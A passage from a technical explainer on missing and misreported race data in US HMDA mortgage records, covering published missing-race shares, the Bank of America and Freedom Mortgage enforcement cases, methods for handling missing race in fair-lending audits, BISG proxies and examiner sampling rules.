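| CFPB | 2018–2022 | Each lender's originated, approved-but-not-accepted and denied applications, with the shares then averaged across lenders | 6.3–8.4% |
| NCRC | 2020 | Applications for owner-occupied, site-built homes of one to four units, without reverse mortgages | 14.9% |
| NCRC | 2020 | Originated loans | 13.6% |
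| NCRC | 2020 | Purchased loans | 75% |
| NCRC | 2021 | The entire dataset, by its own description | 23% |
| del Castillo | 2023 | Borrowers | Over 12% |
| del Castillo | 2023 | Loans sold to other institutions | 90% |
| García and Garriga | 2018–2024 | First-lien home-purchase applications for a main residence, originated or denied | About 15% |
| Richardson | 2024 | Loans | About 11% |

The CFPB's figure is the lowest because it gives every lender equal weight, whether it has 50 applications or 500,000, and the lenders that most often lack the data tend to be large. The CFPB found that the worst tenth of lenders failed to report demographic information 4.4 times as often, on average, as the median lender, and that they accounted for 79% of all records without the information from 2018 to 2022.

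The average across lenders can be much lower than the share across all records, as an invented market shows. Suppose 90 of 100 lenders lack race on 5% of their records, and the other ten lack it on 22%, which is 4.4 times as often. The average across lenders is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 22% = 6.7%. If the ten outliers take 46% of all applications, the share across records is 0.54 × 5% + 0.46 × 22% = 12.8%, and the outliers hold 79% of the records without race. These results are close to the published figures, so the CFPB's 6% to 8% and the 11% to 15% that others report can describe the same market. Auditors who pool records should expect a share near the larger figure.

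Counting purchased loans along with applications raises the share of records missing race. The CFPB's *2023 Mortgage Market Activity and Trends* (2024) gives about 22.7 million applications and 2.8 million purchased loans for 2020. If 15% of the applications and 75% of the purchased loans lacked race, about 21.5% of all records lacked it. Purchased loans would then account for 38% of the records missing race, though they made up 11% of the file.

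NCRC probably calculated its 23% share of 2021 records without demographic data from a narrower base than its wording suggests. It counted 5.2 million such records, which is 20% of the about 26 million applications and purchased loans in the CFPB's tables for that year. A 23% share implies a base of roughly 22.6 million records. The difference is small for most purposes, but anyone extending NCRC's series to later years would need to find out which records it left out.

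Authors also define missing race differently. The CFPB counted a record as lacking demographic information if race and ethnicity were missing, or if sex was missing. García and Garriga sorted applicants by ethnicity first, so an applicant who gives Hispanic ethnicity and declines to give a race counts as Hispanic. An auditor who uses only the derived race field would count the same applicant as "Race Not Available."

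### Purchased loans and recent years

The share of purchased loans with no race reported rose from 75% in 2020 to over 80% in 2021 and 90% in 2023. Of the 20 institutions that reported the most purchases from 2018 to 2020, 15 gave no race on any of them, according to NCRC. Race was missing from 24% of the loans Wells Fargo bought in 2019 and 44% of the 227,689 it bought in 2020. Del Castillo reported that Richardson told Fortune Citibank had pioneered the practice of leaving out race on purchased loans. Citi declined to comment.

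NCRC calls the exemption for purchased loans a loophole and wants the CFPB to close it, arguing that institutions should answer for the fair-lending record of the loans they buy. Dietrich had seen little use in such reporting, since the lender that made the decision normally reports the borrower's race. But if that lender was too small to report under HMDA, the borrower's race appears nowhere in the data. This matters little for an audit of underwriting, which excludes purchased loans anyway, but it leaves almost no data for studying which borrowers' loans large institutions buy.

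For applications, the trend since 2018 is less clear. NCRC found that the share without race rose from 12.1% in 2018 to 14.9% in 2020, and from 10.8% to 13.6% among originated loans. The 2024 figure suggests a modest fall since then. Richardson put the loans with demographic data at about 4.7 million of 5.3 million, which leaves 11% without it. Because both counts are rounded, the true share could be from 9.5% to 13%, and the smaller count may also exclude some types of property.

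No comparable share has been published for 2025, either in the FFIEC's June 2026 announcement of the data or in Richardson's July report on that year's market. Richardson's report does show that mortgage companies made 64.2% of home-purchase loans in 2025, up from 44.6% in 2018. Many of these companies take applications mainly online, where the race field stays empty if the applicant declines to answer, so this shift tends to increase the share of records missing race. An auditor can calculate the share for any sample by counting the records, and should report it with its denominator next to the denial rates.

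### Lenders and loan officers who rarely record race

Most lenders obtain race and ethnicity information from nearly everyone. The CFPB found that three-quarters of lenders had it on at least 88% of their records. The median lender lacked it on 2.7% to 5.7% of records, depending on the year, and the lender at the 90th percentile lacked it on 15.9% to 18.8%.

The CFPB gave several possible reasons for high rates: deliberate misreporting, weak procedures, poor monitoring of loan officers, and application forms that discourage an answer. Its figures for individual loan officers suggest that staff are a cause. In 2022, over 7,000 officers reported "not provided" on 95% or more of their applications. If each applicant independently had a 15% chance of declining, the chance that ten in a row would decline would be about six in a billion. But an officer with one or two applications could reach 100%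 by chance, and the CFPB mentions no minimum number of applications. Officers who deal only with online applicants might also have high rates without misreporting.

NCRC also attributes missing race and ethnicity data to the way lenders ask. Since 2018, applicants who are Asian, Hispanic or Pacific Islander have been able to choose a more specific category, such as Filipino or Cuban. NCRC (2024) reported that over 80% of Asian applicants, 60% of Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and 55% of Hispanic applicants did so in 2023, and takes this as a sign that people are willing to answer. But these percentages cover only applicants who had already stated a race or ethnicity, so they are weak evidence about those who gave neither. The differences between lenders and between loan officers are stronger evidence that the way lenders ask matters.

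### The Bank of America case

Bank of America started, stopped and restarted its checks on staff, so its internal records show how much of the missing race and ethnicity data can come from staff. This account comes from the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings. From 2016 to 2020, the bank took about 75% of its applications by telephone. Its policy required loan officers to read a script that asked for the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex and explained that the applicant could decline.

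In early 2013 the bank found that officers based at or near its branches were recording "not provided" on about 13% of applications, compared with about 10% at other large banks. That July it began a monthly report on each of these officers. The company-wide rate fell from 13% to 6% by the first quarter of 2016. After the bank ended the monthly reports, the rate rose to 9% within a year and to 17% by the beginning of 2020.

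One customer complaint in 2020 led the bank to look again. It found 113 loan officers who had recorded a refusal on every application they took from January to March of that year, and later about 290 more who had done the same in some three-month period between 2016 and 2021. The bank had over 4,500 loan officers and more than 300,000 applications a year, so an average officer handled about 17 in three months. The CFPB concluded that these officers and others were not asking the questions and falsely recorded that applicants had declined to answer. Once the bank resumed the monthly reports, retrained its staff and began recording the branch-based officers' calls, the rate quickly fell almost to its earlier low.

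If customers were equally willing to answer throughout, a refusal rate near 6% was normal for this bank, and roughly two-thirds of the "not provided" entries at the 17% peak (11 of 17 percentage points) came from the staff. The bank disputed the scale of the problem, saying it had properly collected the data in 99% of applications in the years under review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America Over Mortgage Lending Data Submissions*. That would mean nearly all the refusals recorded at the peak were genuine, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly the rate fell once managers were watching.

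The order imposed a $12 million penalty and required the bank to record telephone applications, audit a sample of them, and coach or discipline officers with high rates. It was due to run until at least November 2028, according to National Mortgage News' *Bank of America exits CFPB monitoring three years early*. The CFPB terminated it on June 5, 2025, saying the bank had paid the penalty, produced a compliance plan and an annual report, and improved its systems. This ended monitoring under the order but did not change the bank's duties under Regulation C.

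The order did not require the bank to reconstruct the race of past applicants, and the bank could not have done so reliably for most of them. Bank of America's data for these years therefore show a swing in missing race that its applicants did not cause. Outside researchers can look for similar cases by tabulating the share of applications marked "not provided" for each lender and year. Only the lender and the regulators can trace the problem to individual loan officers, because the public file does not identify them.

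### How records without race differ from the rest

Missing race would matter less if it struck applications at random. Dietrich tested this by comparing applications with and without race, leaving out purchased loans, and found that they ended differently in every year from 1993 to 1999. The results for conventional loans in 1999 were:

| Loan purpose | Originated: with race / without | Denied: with race / without | Withdrawn: with race / without |
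|---|---|---|---|
| Home purchase | 53% / 44% | 29% / 28% | 6% / 13% |
| Home improvement | 59% / 31% | 27% / 40% | 3% / 16% |
| Refinancing | 56% / 24% | 19% / 34% | 12% / 24% |

Applications for home purchase, refinancing and home improvement were all more likely to become loans when the applicant's race was recorded. For home purchase, the denial rates were almost equal, and most of the difference arose because applications without race data were withdrawn more often. Dietrich suggested that these applicants were comparing lenders. An application that ends early also gives the lender less chance to collect the applicant's race. For refinancing and home improvement, lenders denied applications without race data far more often, so an auditor who drops those records removes a group with an unusually high denial rate.

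Among home buyers, applicants without recorded race earned about $10,000 a year more than other applicants, but among those refinancing, they earned about $11,000 less. A pattern in who leaves out race on one type of loan may therefore not hold for another.

Researchers have not settled whether Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely to have no race recorded. Dietrich compared counties from 1993 to 1998, holding income, education, unemployment and other characteristics constant. Where the Black share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, the share of applications with no race recorded was about 1.8 points higher for refinancing and 0.3 points higher for home purchase. For the Hispanic share, the differences were 1.6 points for refinancing and 0.6 for home purchase. These are county-level results, so applying them to individuals assumes that applicants resemble the county's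 population. Dietrich also had no data on creditworthiness, so the pattern may partly arise because applicants with weaker credit were more likely to have no race recorded. An earlier study by Huck of ten metropolitan areas in 1997 found that applications with no race recorded were spread fairly evenly across racial groups.

More recent evidence is also mixed. In the 2021 data, reported income was $180,000 on records without race, compared with $157,000 for Asian borrowers, the group with the next highest income. NCRC thought the records without race might include a larger share of White and Asian borrowers. By 2024 it had concluded that their racial mix was closer to that of other loans than people had assumed, and it began to leave them out when calculating each group's share of lending. This change raises every group's share, so figures from NCRC's older reports are not directly comparable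 with its recent ones. For example, if 9 of 100 loans go to Black borrowers and 12 have no recorded race, the Black share is 9% by the old method and 10.2% by the new one.

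## How missing race changes a measured gap, and what an auditor can do

Auditors who compare denial rates by race usually drop records with no race listed. This is harmless if those records resemble the others, but lenders have often denied applicants without recorded race at a different rate. In the invented market below, only 7.4% of records lack race, yet an auditor who drops them would measure a gap of 8.4 percentage points when the true gap is 10. The data alone are consistent with any gap from 1.6 to 20.7 points.

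### What the absence of race depends on

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing:

- Race is missing completely at random if every application has the same chance of lacking it. Dropping the incomplete records then leaves a smaller sample with the same denial rates, apart from chance.
- Race is missing at random if the chance depends only on facts that the file gives for every application, such as the lender's decision. The name is misleading, because the pattern can be strong, but the auditor can see it and correct for it.
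- Race is missing not at random if the chance depends on race itself, even among applications with the same decision and the same recorded characteristics. The auditor cannot see this pattern, because the fact needed to check it is the missing one.

In the invented market, lenders decided 8,000 applications from White applicants, denying 10%, and 2,000 from Black applicants, denying 20%. Suppose race is missing on 5% of approvals and 25% of denials in both groups. The file then gives race for 6,840 of the 7,200 White approvals and 600 of the 800 White denials, so the measured White denial rate is 600/7,440, or 8.1%. It gives race for 1,520 of the 1,600 Black approvals and 300 of the 400 Black denials, so the measured Black denial rate is 300/1,820, or 16.5%. The table compares this case with others.

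| Race is missing on | White denial rate | Black denial rate | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 800/8,000 = 10.0% | 400/2,000 = 20.0% | 10.0 points | 2.25 |
| 5% of White and 30% of Black applications, whatever the decision | 760/7,600 = 10.0% | 280/1,400 = 20.0% | 10.0 points | 2.25 |
| 5% of approvals, 25% of denials | 600/7,440 = 8.1% | 300/1,820 = 16.5% | 8.4 points | 2.25 |
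| 5% of approvals, 25% of White denials, 40% of Black denials | 600/7,440 = 8.1% | 240/1,760 = 13.6% | 5.6 points | 1.80 |
| 5% of White approvals, 20% of Black approvals, 25% of denials | 600/7,440 = 8.1% | 300/1,580 = 19.0% | 10.9 points | 2.67 |

When whether race is missing depends only on the applicant's race, the measured gap is correct, but the measured Black share of applications falls from 20% to 15.6% (1,400 of 9,000).

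When whether race is missing depends only on the lender's decision, the gap in denial rates shrinks but the odds ratio stays the same. A group's odds of denial are its denials divided by its approvals, and the odds ratio is the Black odds divided by the White odds. If a quarter of denials and a twentieth of approvals lack race, dropping them multiplies both groups' odds by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. A logit model estimates an odds ratio, so this pattern doesn't bias that estimate either. If the auditor converts it into a percentage-point gap, however, the gap will be wrong because the model's denial rates are too low.

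If missingness depends on race and decision together, it can distort both measures in either direction. Dietrich expected missing race to make the raw gap too small and the adjusted gap too large. The second prediction was based on race being missing more often for denied applications and in counties with more Black and Hispanic residents. But Dietrich also noted that the bias in a logit model depends on how race relates to missingness among applications with the same decision. County totals cannot reveal that relationship. In the invented market, losing race data for more of the Black applicants who were denied lowers the odds ratio, and losing it for more of those who were approved raises it.

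### How large the effect was in the 1990s

Huck (2000), in *Home mortgage lending by applicant race/ethnicity*, used 1997 data from ten metropolitan areas to compare approval rates for applications with recorded race to the true rates for all applications. According to Dietrich's summary, approval rates were consistently higher for the applications with recorded race, especially for refinancing and home improvement loans.

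Dietrich's national figures for 1999 follow the same pattern. The table shows conventional-loan denial rates calculated from these figures, with denials as a share of all originated, approved-but-not-accepted and denied applications. The rates are approximate because Dietrich rounded the underlying shares to whole percentages.

| Loan purpose | Denial rate, records with race | Denial rate, all records | Denials without race | Approvals without race |
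|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home purchase | 31.5% | 31.7% | 11% | 10% |
| Home improvement | 27.8% | 33.5% | 40% | 22% |
| Refinancing | 22.6% | 30.2% | 48% | 23% |

If lenders in the invented market lost race at these rates for both groups, an auditor who dropped the records without race would measure the 10-point gap as 9.9 points for home purchase, 8.2 for home improvement and 7.5 for refinancing. Dropping those records made little difference for home purchase in 1999, even though about a tenth of home purchase records lacked race. *Mortgage Applications with Missing Race Data* (Dietrich, 2002) extended the series to 2000 and again found that race was missing for systematic reasons.

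These figures are more than 25 years old, and the ways lenders take applications have changed. An auditor can compute the last two columns for any recent year from the race and action-taken fields, and should do so separately for each loan purpose before choosing how to handle the missing data. If the shares are similar for approvals and denials, dropping the records with missing race is defensible, although the missing data could still follow a pattern that also depends on race.

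### Dropping the records

In 2024, NCRC began leaving loans without race data out of its calculation of each group's share of lending. It said these loans dilute the information in the other 88% and create a category that has no counterpart in the census figures it compares those shares with.

The new method gives the right share only if borrowers whose race is missing have the same racial mix as the others. NCRC's evidence on this is mixed. In the 2023 data, borrowers with missing race had higher incomes and larger loans, borrowed less relative to the property's value, and paid a smaller premium over the average interest rate. NCRC took these differences as a reason to separate the two sets of records before any analysis by race, and they are also a reason to doubt that the two sets have the same racial mix.

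Missing race casts more doubt on some findings than on others. NCRC (2025) put the Black share of 2024 home-purchase loans at 8.9%, against 11.7% of the adult population, and the Hispanic share at 17.7%, against 16.8%. If 11% of these loans lacked race, as in NCRC's wider set of loans that year, Black borrowers would still be under-represented unless they took out more than about 34% of the loans without race, which is hard to believe. Under the same assumption, Hispanic borrowers would fall below their population share if they took out less than about 9.5% of the loans without race, which is possible.

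### Keeping an "unknown" group

An auditor can keep every record and treat missing race as a category of its own, as Dietrich suggested. The regression for the adjusted gap then gains a term:

denied(i) = a + b × group(i) + u × unknown(i) + c × x(i) + error(i)

Here unknown(i) is 1 if application i lacks race, in which case group(i) is 0. Keeping these records helps to estimate c, the effect of characteristics such as income. It adds little information about b, the gap between Black and White applicants, because the applicants' race is unknown. In the invented market, with no other characteristics in the model, b is 8.4 points, the same as after dropping the records.

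The coefficient u is more useful as a warning. When race is missing on 5% of approvals and 25% of denials, the unknown group has 740 applications, 300 of them denied. Its denial rate is 40.5%, 32.5 points above the White rate. From a difference that large, an auditor knows that the applications with missing race are not a random sample.

Keeping the records with missing race but leaving out the "unknown" term is a worse mistake than dropping those records, because the regression then treats applicants with no recorded race as White. The White denial rate would rise to 900/8,180, or 11.0%, and the gap would shrink to 5.5 points.

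### Reweighting the records that have race

Reweighting lets each complete record stand in for similar records that lack race:

weight(i) = 1 / (share of records like i that have race)

In the invented market, race is recorded for 8,360 of 8,800 approvals (95%) and 900 of 1,200 denials (75%). The auditor therefore counts each approval with a recorded race as 1/0.95 approvals and each such denial as 1/0.75 denials. The 600 White denials become 800, the 300 Black denials become 400, approvals return to 7,200 for White applicants and 1,600 for Black applicants, and the gap is 10 points again.

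The correction is exact because whether race was missing depended only on the decision. If race is instead missing on 40% of Black denials and 25% of White ones, an auditor can see only that 70% of all denials have race recorded. Weighting denials by 1/0.70 gives denial rates of 17.6% for Black applicants and 10.6% for White applicants. The resulting gap of 7.0 points is closer to the truth than the 5.6 points from dropping the records, but it is still 3 points below the true gap of 10.

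The weights should depend on more than the lending decision. Because a small share of lenders accounts for most of the missing race data, weights should at least differ by lender and loan purpose. The method breaks down at a lender that almost never records race. If 90% of its applications lack race, each application with race recorded must represent ten, and the few applicants who reported their race may differ from those who didn't.

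Dietrich also mentioned sample selection models, which estimate one equation for whether race is recorded and another for the lender's decision, and allow the errors in the two equations to be correlated. In principle, these models can handle cases where race is missing for reasons not recorded in the data, but they work best with a variable that affects whether lenders record race and doesn't affect whether they approve the loan. The application channel might be such a variable, though the public file omits it.

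### Bounds on the true gap

An auditor who does not want to assume anything about the missing records can ask how large or small the gap could be. Let D and A stand for a group's recorded denials and approvals, and let U(d) and U(a) stand for the denials and approvals without race. The gap is largest if all the unknown denials are Black and all the unknown approvals White:

largest gap = [D(Black) + U(d)] / [D(Black) + U(d) + A(Black)] − D(White) / [D(White) + A(White) + U(a)]

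The opposite assignment gives the smallest gap. When race is missing on 5% of approvals and 25% of denials, the invented market has 440 approvals and 300 denials in which the applicant's race is unknown.

| Assignment of the 740 unknown applicants | Black denial rate | White denial rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials Black, approvals White | 600/2,120 = 28.3% | 600/7,880 = 7.6% | 20.7 points |
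| Denials White, approvals Black | 300/2,260 = 13.3% | 900/7,740 = 11.6% | 1.6 points |

The range is wide because denials are scarce. The 740 records with missing race are 7.4% of the file but include a quarter of all denials, and those 300 denials equal the number recorded for Black applicants. Even so, the bounds show that the gap is above zero. In a market with a smaller gap or more missing records, the range could include zero, and the data alone would not show which group lenders denied more often.

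Neither extreme is plausible, so the auditor can add an explicit assumption. If between 20% and 50% of the unknown denials, and between 10% and 30% of the unknown approvals, came from Black applicants, the gap lies between 7.4 and 13.0 points. Readers who think these ranges are too narrow can widen them and recalculate, which they cannot do with a single corrected figure.

### Estimating race with BISG

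Race proxies attempt to fill the gap in the record. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) came from health research and estimates race from a surname and an address. The CFPB adopted it for car loans and other non-mortgage credit, and relied on it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with the auto lender Ally Bank. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the procedure, which amounts to six steps:

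1. Clean the applicant's surname by removing titles and special characters and splitting double names.
2. Look up the surname in a Census Bureau list of 151,671 names that covers about 90% of the population. For a double name, try the first part and then the second.
3. Take from the list the share of people with that name in each of six racial and ethnic groups. For Smith, the share who are non-Hispanic White is 73%.
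4. Place the address in its census block group, an area smaller than a tract. If the address is less exact, use the ZIP code.
5. For each racial group, find the share of its adult population nationwide that lives in that area.
6. Combine the shares from steps 3 and 5 with Bayes' theorem.

The formula for the last step is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g. The sum runs over all groups r′.

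Suppose that 70% of people with a certain surname are White and 30% are Black. One of them lives in a block group with 300 of the country's 150 million White adults (2 per million) and 270 of its 27 million Black adults (10 per million). The probability that this person is Black is 0.3 × 10 / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2), or 68%, compared with 30% based on the surname alone.

BISG assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are unrelated. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, argue that this assumption is often implausible because relatives who share a surname may live near each other. The method also loses records. The CFPB excluded applicants whose surnames were not on the surname list, which leaves out about a tenth of the population, and those whose addresses it could not locate.

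### What the public file allows

Lenders do not report applicants' names under HMDA, so only a lender, or a regulator with access to its loan files, can run BISG on mortgage applicants. An outside auditor has the census tract and can use only the geographic half of the method. If 30% of a tract's residents are Black, every applicant there whose race is missing gets a 30% chance of being Black. This estimate is weak in mixed neighborhoods. It is also less reliable for home purchases, because the tract is the property's and the buyer may never have lived there.

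Even a tract proxy that gets the totals right can fail to correct the gap. In the invented market, 180 of the 740 applicants without race are Black, or 24.3%. An auditor who gives each of the 740 a 24.3% chance of being Black assigns 73 of the 300 unknown denials and 107 of the 440 unknown approvals to the Black group. The measured gap is then 8.3 points, slightly further from the correct 10 points than after dropping the records. This is wrong because it uses the same chance for denied and approved applicants. Among records with race, Black applicants account for 33.3% of denials but 18.2% of approvals, and assigning the unknown records at those rates gives the correct gap. An auditor who fills in race should estimate it separately for each decision, preferably from applicants in the same tracts who did give their race.

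Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that proxies generally cannot determine a gap when one dataset has the decisions and another has race. They can only narrow its range. If a share q of the applicants in an area are Black and lenders deny a share d of all applicants there, the share who are both Black and denied must lie between two limits:

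larger of (0, q + d − 1) ≤ share Black and denied ≤ smaller of (q, d)

In an area where 30% of applicants are Black and lenders deny 20% of all applicants, the Black denial rate could be anything from 0% to 67%. If 95% are Black and lenders still deny 20%, the Black denial rate must be between 15.8% and 21.1%. Segregated areas are therefore much more informative about this rate than mixed ones. Kallus and colleagues tried their method on public HMDA data, including a version that used only each county's racial mix.

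Their setting is harder than a normal HMDA audit because they treat race as missing for everyone. When most records include race, a proxy for the rest can narrow the range of possible gaps. In the invented market, if the auditor knew that 180 of the 740 applicants of unknown race were Black, but not which ones, the range would shrink from 1.6–20.7 points to 3.8–15.0 points.

### How proxies distort a gap

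A proxy for race can be accurate for most people and still give the wrong gap. Suppose an auditor has no race data for the invented market and labels applicants by neighborhood. One neighborhood has 1,400 Black and 600 White applicants, and the auditor labels all 2,000 Black. The rest of the market has 600 Black and 7,400 White applicants, and the auditor labels all 8,000 White. These labels are right for 88% of applicants. The true denial rates are still 20% for Black applicants and 10% for White applicants.

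If denials depend only on race, the proxy understates the gap because each labeled group includes applicants of the other race. The denial rates become 17% for applicants labeled Black and 10.75% for those labeled White, a gap of 6.25 points. If lenders instead deny 24% of all applicants in the first neighborhood, perhaps because incomes there are lower, and 9% elsewhere, the proxy gives a gap of 15 points. The same labels can therefore understate the gap by more than a third or overstate it by half.

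Xin and colleagues derived the mixing effect for regressions with any number of groups. For two groups without other characteristics, their result reduces to:

expected measured gap = (Black share of those labeled Black − Black share of those labeled White) × true gap

In the example this is (0.70 − 0.075) × 10, or 6.25 points. The formula is correct only if mislabeled people have the same outcomes as others of their race. To test a proxy in practice, Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters, who had stated their race, to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. The proxy's errors varied with the racial mix and economic conditions of the ZIP code. They were still related to premiums after the regression adjusted for other factors, so the proxy made some differences smaller and others larger. Because the premiums were area averages unrelated to loan decisions, the study shows how proxies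 fail but not how much they would distort a mortgage audit.

The evidence from lending is also mixed. A 2014 study commissioned by AFSA, a trade group for consumer lenders, tested the CFPB's method, BISG, on mortgage applicants whose race was known. Counting applicants as Black only if BISG gave them at least an 80% probability of being Black identified fewer than a quarter of the Black applicants. Using the probabilities directly, without a cutoff, overstated disparities. AFSA's members had an interest in that result, but Xin and colleagues' review of earlier mortgage studies also describes regressions in which BISG overstated the gap.

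Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found the opposite in small-business lending. They used applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards each application to several lenders. The lenders had not recorded race, so the researchers classified applicants' LinkedIn photographs with a machine-learning model and checked the results by hand. Among about 12,000 applicants, the approval rate was 8.5% for non-Black applicants and 6.2% for Black applicants when race was identified from photographs, a gap of 2.3 points. When race was estimated with BISG, the gap was 1.3 points, 43% smaller.

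They checked both measures against borrowers' own answers in the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal pandemic scheme for businesses. The correlation with stated Black race was 0.87 for the photographs and 0.52 for BISG. BISG made more than twice as many errors as correct identifications of Black borrowers, partly because Black and White Americans share many surnames. Of the ten most common surnames among Black Americans, only Jackson is held mostly by Black people (53%).

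Greenwald and colleagues give a formula for the resulting bias. If BISG is right on average about the Black share of applicants, then

true Black approval rate − measured Black approval rate = covariance(approved, B − q) / (Black share of applicants)

where B is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for anyone else, and q is the BISG probability of being Black. The measured rate is too high when lenders tend to approve people whom BISG wrongly considers Black and reject Black applicants whom it misses.

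They suggest that lenders may have caused part of this error by favoring applicants whom a regulator using BISG would likely classify as Black. In their model, misclassification hides about a fifth of the true gap even if lenders ignore the proxy, so such behavior could explain some of the rest of the error. But they do not observe lenders' motives, and their sample includes only business owners with a matching LinkedIn profile. The 43% figure should not serve as a correction factor for mortgage data.

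### What an audit should disclose

Readers need enough information to judge whichever remedy an auditor chooses. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposed an Audit Disclosure Standard with nine reporting fields. Its central rule is that an audit should publish each rate beside a baseline, the value the rate would take from ordinary variation alone. The audit should also state which options it compared and report effects by race, by sex, and for combined groups such as Black women.

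Tomar tested how missing race and sex labels affect audits that recommend a method for making a predictive model fairer, using four prediction tasks from US census survey data. Hiding some or all of the labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random seed (the number that starts a computer's random choices) changed it in 53.8%. Tomar warns that the reruns also drew different rows of data, so comparing the two percentages does not isolate the effect of missing labels.

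Despite this result, missing race can still distort a gap measured from HMDA data, because Tomar hid labels from the methods but kept them for measuring the gaps, while an HMDA auditor lacks them for the measurement itself. The advice on baselines still applies, and an auditor can construct one from the records that have race. In the invented market, hiding race at random on a further 7.4% of those records would typically move the measured gap by about 0.3 points. Hiding it on 5% of approvals and 25% of denials would lower the gap from 8.4 to 7.0 points. Readers can see from the comparison that the pattern of missing race matters much more than the number of records lost, and that the pattern probably lowered the published gap.

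An HMDA audit should also report the share of records missing race for each decision and loan purpose, the rule for handling them, and how the gap changes under another rule. If it uses a proxy for race, it should name the proxy and say whether the auditor estimated race separately for approvals and denials, and how many records the proxy could not classify.

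## Wrong and inconsistent values in fields that are filled in

An auditor can count the records that lack race, but can usually detect a wrong race, income or decision only by checking the lender's loan file. Regulators compare records with loan files, but only in small samples. Freedom Mortgage, one of the country's largest lenders, had to correct nearly a fifth of the applications it reported for 2020.

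### Checks at filing and examiners' samples

The online system that receives HMDA registers automatically checks each one before the lender can complete its submission. It rejects nonexistent codes and impossible combinations, such as a co-applicant's age on an application with no co-applicant. It also flags unlikely values, which the lender can correct or confirm. For example, a debt-to-income ratio (DTI) of 0.44% suggests that someone typed a fraction instead of a percentage. Other checks apply to the whole register, such as whether an unusually large share of applications was withdrawn.

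None of these checks involves the loan file. If a loan officer records a Black applicant as White, the code is valid and the record passes.

Under guidelines that the FFIEC (2017) issued for data collected from 2018 on, an examiner from a regulatory agency draws a random sample of a lender's records, asks for the matching loan files and counts the unexplained differences in each field. The examiner may stop after a first batch if no field has two or more errors, and otherwise reviews the rest of the sample. When the errors in any field reach the resubmission threshold, the lender must correct that field throughout its register and file again.

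| Records in the register | First batch | Full sample | Errors in one field that trigger resubmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50 | 15 | 30 | 3 (10.0%) |
| 51–100 | 20 | 30 | 3 (10.0%) |
| 101–130 | 29 | 47 | 3 (6.4%) |
| 131–190 | 29 | 56 | 3 (5.4%) |
| 191–500 | 30 | 59 | 3 (5.1%) |
| 501–100,000 | 35 | 79 | 4 (5.1%) |
| More than 100,000 | 61 | 159 | 4 (2.5%) |

In this count, examiners ignore differences of up to three days in the application date or the date of the decision (if the year is right), differences of up to $1,000 in the loan amount, and rounding errors in income. They allow no such tolerance for race, debt-to-income ratio, property value, denial reasons or action taken. They count several wrong entries in one applicant's race fields as a single error.

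An examiner can also order a correction when errors are below the threshold but would make analysis unreliable. The FFIEC's example is a lender that codes withdrawn applications as denials so often that nobody could compare its treatment of different groups. However, the CFPB explained when the 2017 guidelines came out that they dropped an older rule requiring a lender to refile its entire register if too many sampled files had an error in any field.

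Samples this small often miss errors. Suppose a lender with 50,000 records has one field wrong on 5% of them, scattered at random. The first batch of 35 would show the two errors needed to continue to the full sample of 79 about 53% of the time. When it did, the full sample would reach the four errors that require refiling about 79% of the time. The chance that the lender has to refile is therefore about 42% (0.53 × 0.79). With 2% of records wrong the chance is about 5%, and with 10% wrong it is about 86%. Even after an examination, an auditor should expect some fields at some lenders to be wrong on a few percent of records.

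### Freedom Mortgage

In 2019 the CFPB found that Freedom Mortgage, a nonbank mortgage lender, had intentionally misreported applicants' race and ethnicity. Managers or other loan officers had told certain loan officers to select non-Hispanic White whenever an applicant gave no answer. Freedom paid a $1.75 million penalty, and the CFPB ordered it to improve its compliance systems.

Freedom's register for 2020 covered more than 700,000 applications. The CFPB reviewed 159 of the files and found 51 errors, so Freedom had to refile. The new version corrected over 174,000 entries across 35 fields. The corrections affected nearly 20% of the applications, or roughly 140,000, with an average of 1.2 wrong entries each. The CFPB's announcement doesn't break the corrections down by field, so it doesn't show how much they changed Freedom's denial rates.

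The CFPB sued in October 2023. When the two sides settled in June 2024, the CFPB said the cause this time was systemic problems in how Freedom managed compliance. Freedom paid $3.95 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and the CFPB ended the 2019 order. The *Stipulated Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2024) required an independent auditor to test at least 159 records every quarter for five years. Freedom had to trace each error to its cause and correct all other records that the same cause had affected.

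The judgment also required Freedom to test its registers for 2021, 2022 and 2023 and refile any corrections by September 10, 2025. The Three-Year file for 2021, nominally the final version, could have been frozen as early as January 2025, so it may lack those corrections. Anyone studying Freedom, or a market where it lends heavily, should compare the freeze date with that deadline.

### Stated and observed race

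Even when lenders follow the rules, the race field mixes applicants' own answers with lenders' guesses from appearance or surname. In a CFPB report, *An Updated Review of the New and Revised Data Points in HMDA*, Liu, Jo and colleagues (2020) found that lenders had guessed the race of about 5% of applicants in 2018 and 4% in 2019. The 2019 share ranged from 3.5% of applicants recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native to 5.4% of those recorded as Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander.

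A CFPB working paper compared the race that applicants stated and the race that lenders identified with race proxies. According to Inside Mortgage Finance, the lender-identified race matched the proxies more closely, and the differences were largest for Hispanic and Black applicants.

A lender who judges race by surname uses much the same evidence as a proxy, so the two will tend to agree and to make the same errors. Both may classify a Black applicant named Smith who lives in a mostly White area as White, for example. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that lenders' guesses are more accurate than applicants' own answers. An analyst who tests a proxy against observed race will overrate the proxy, and should test it only on applicants who stated their race.

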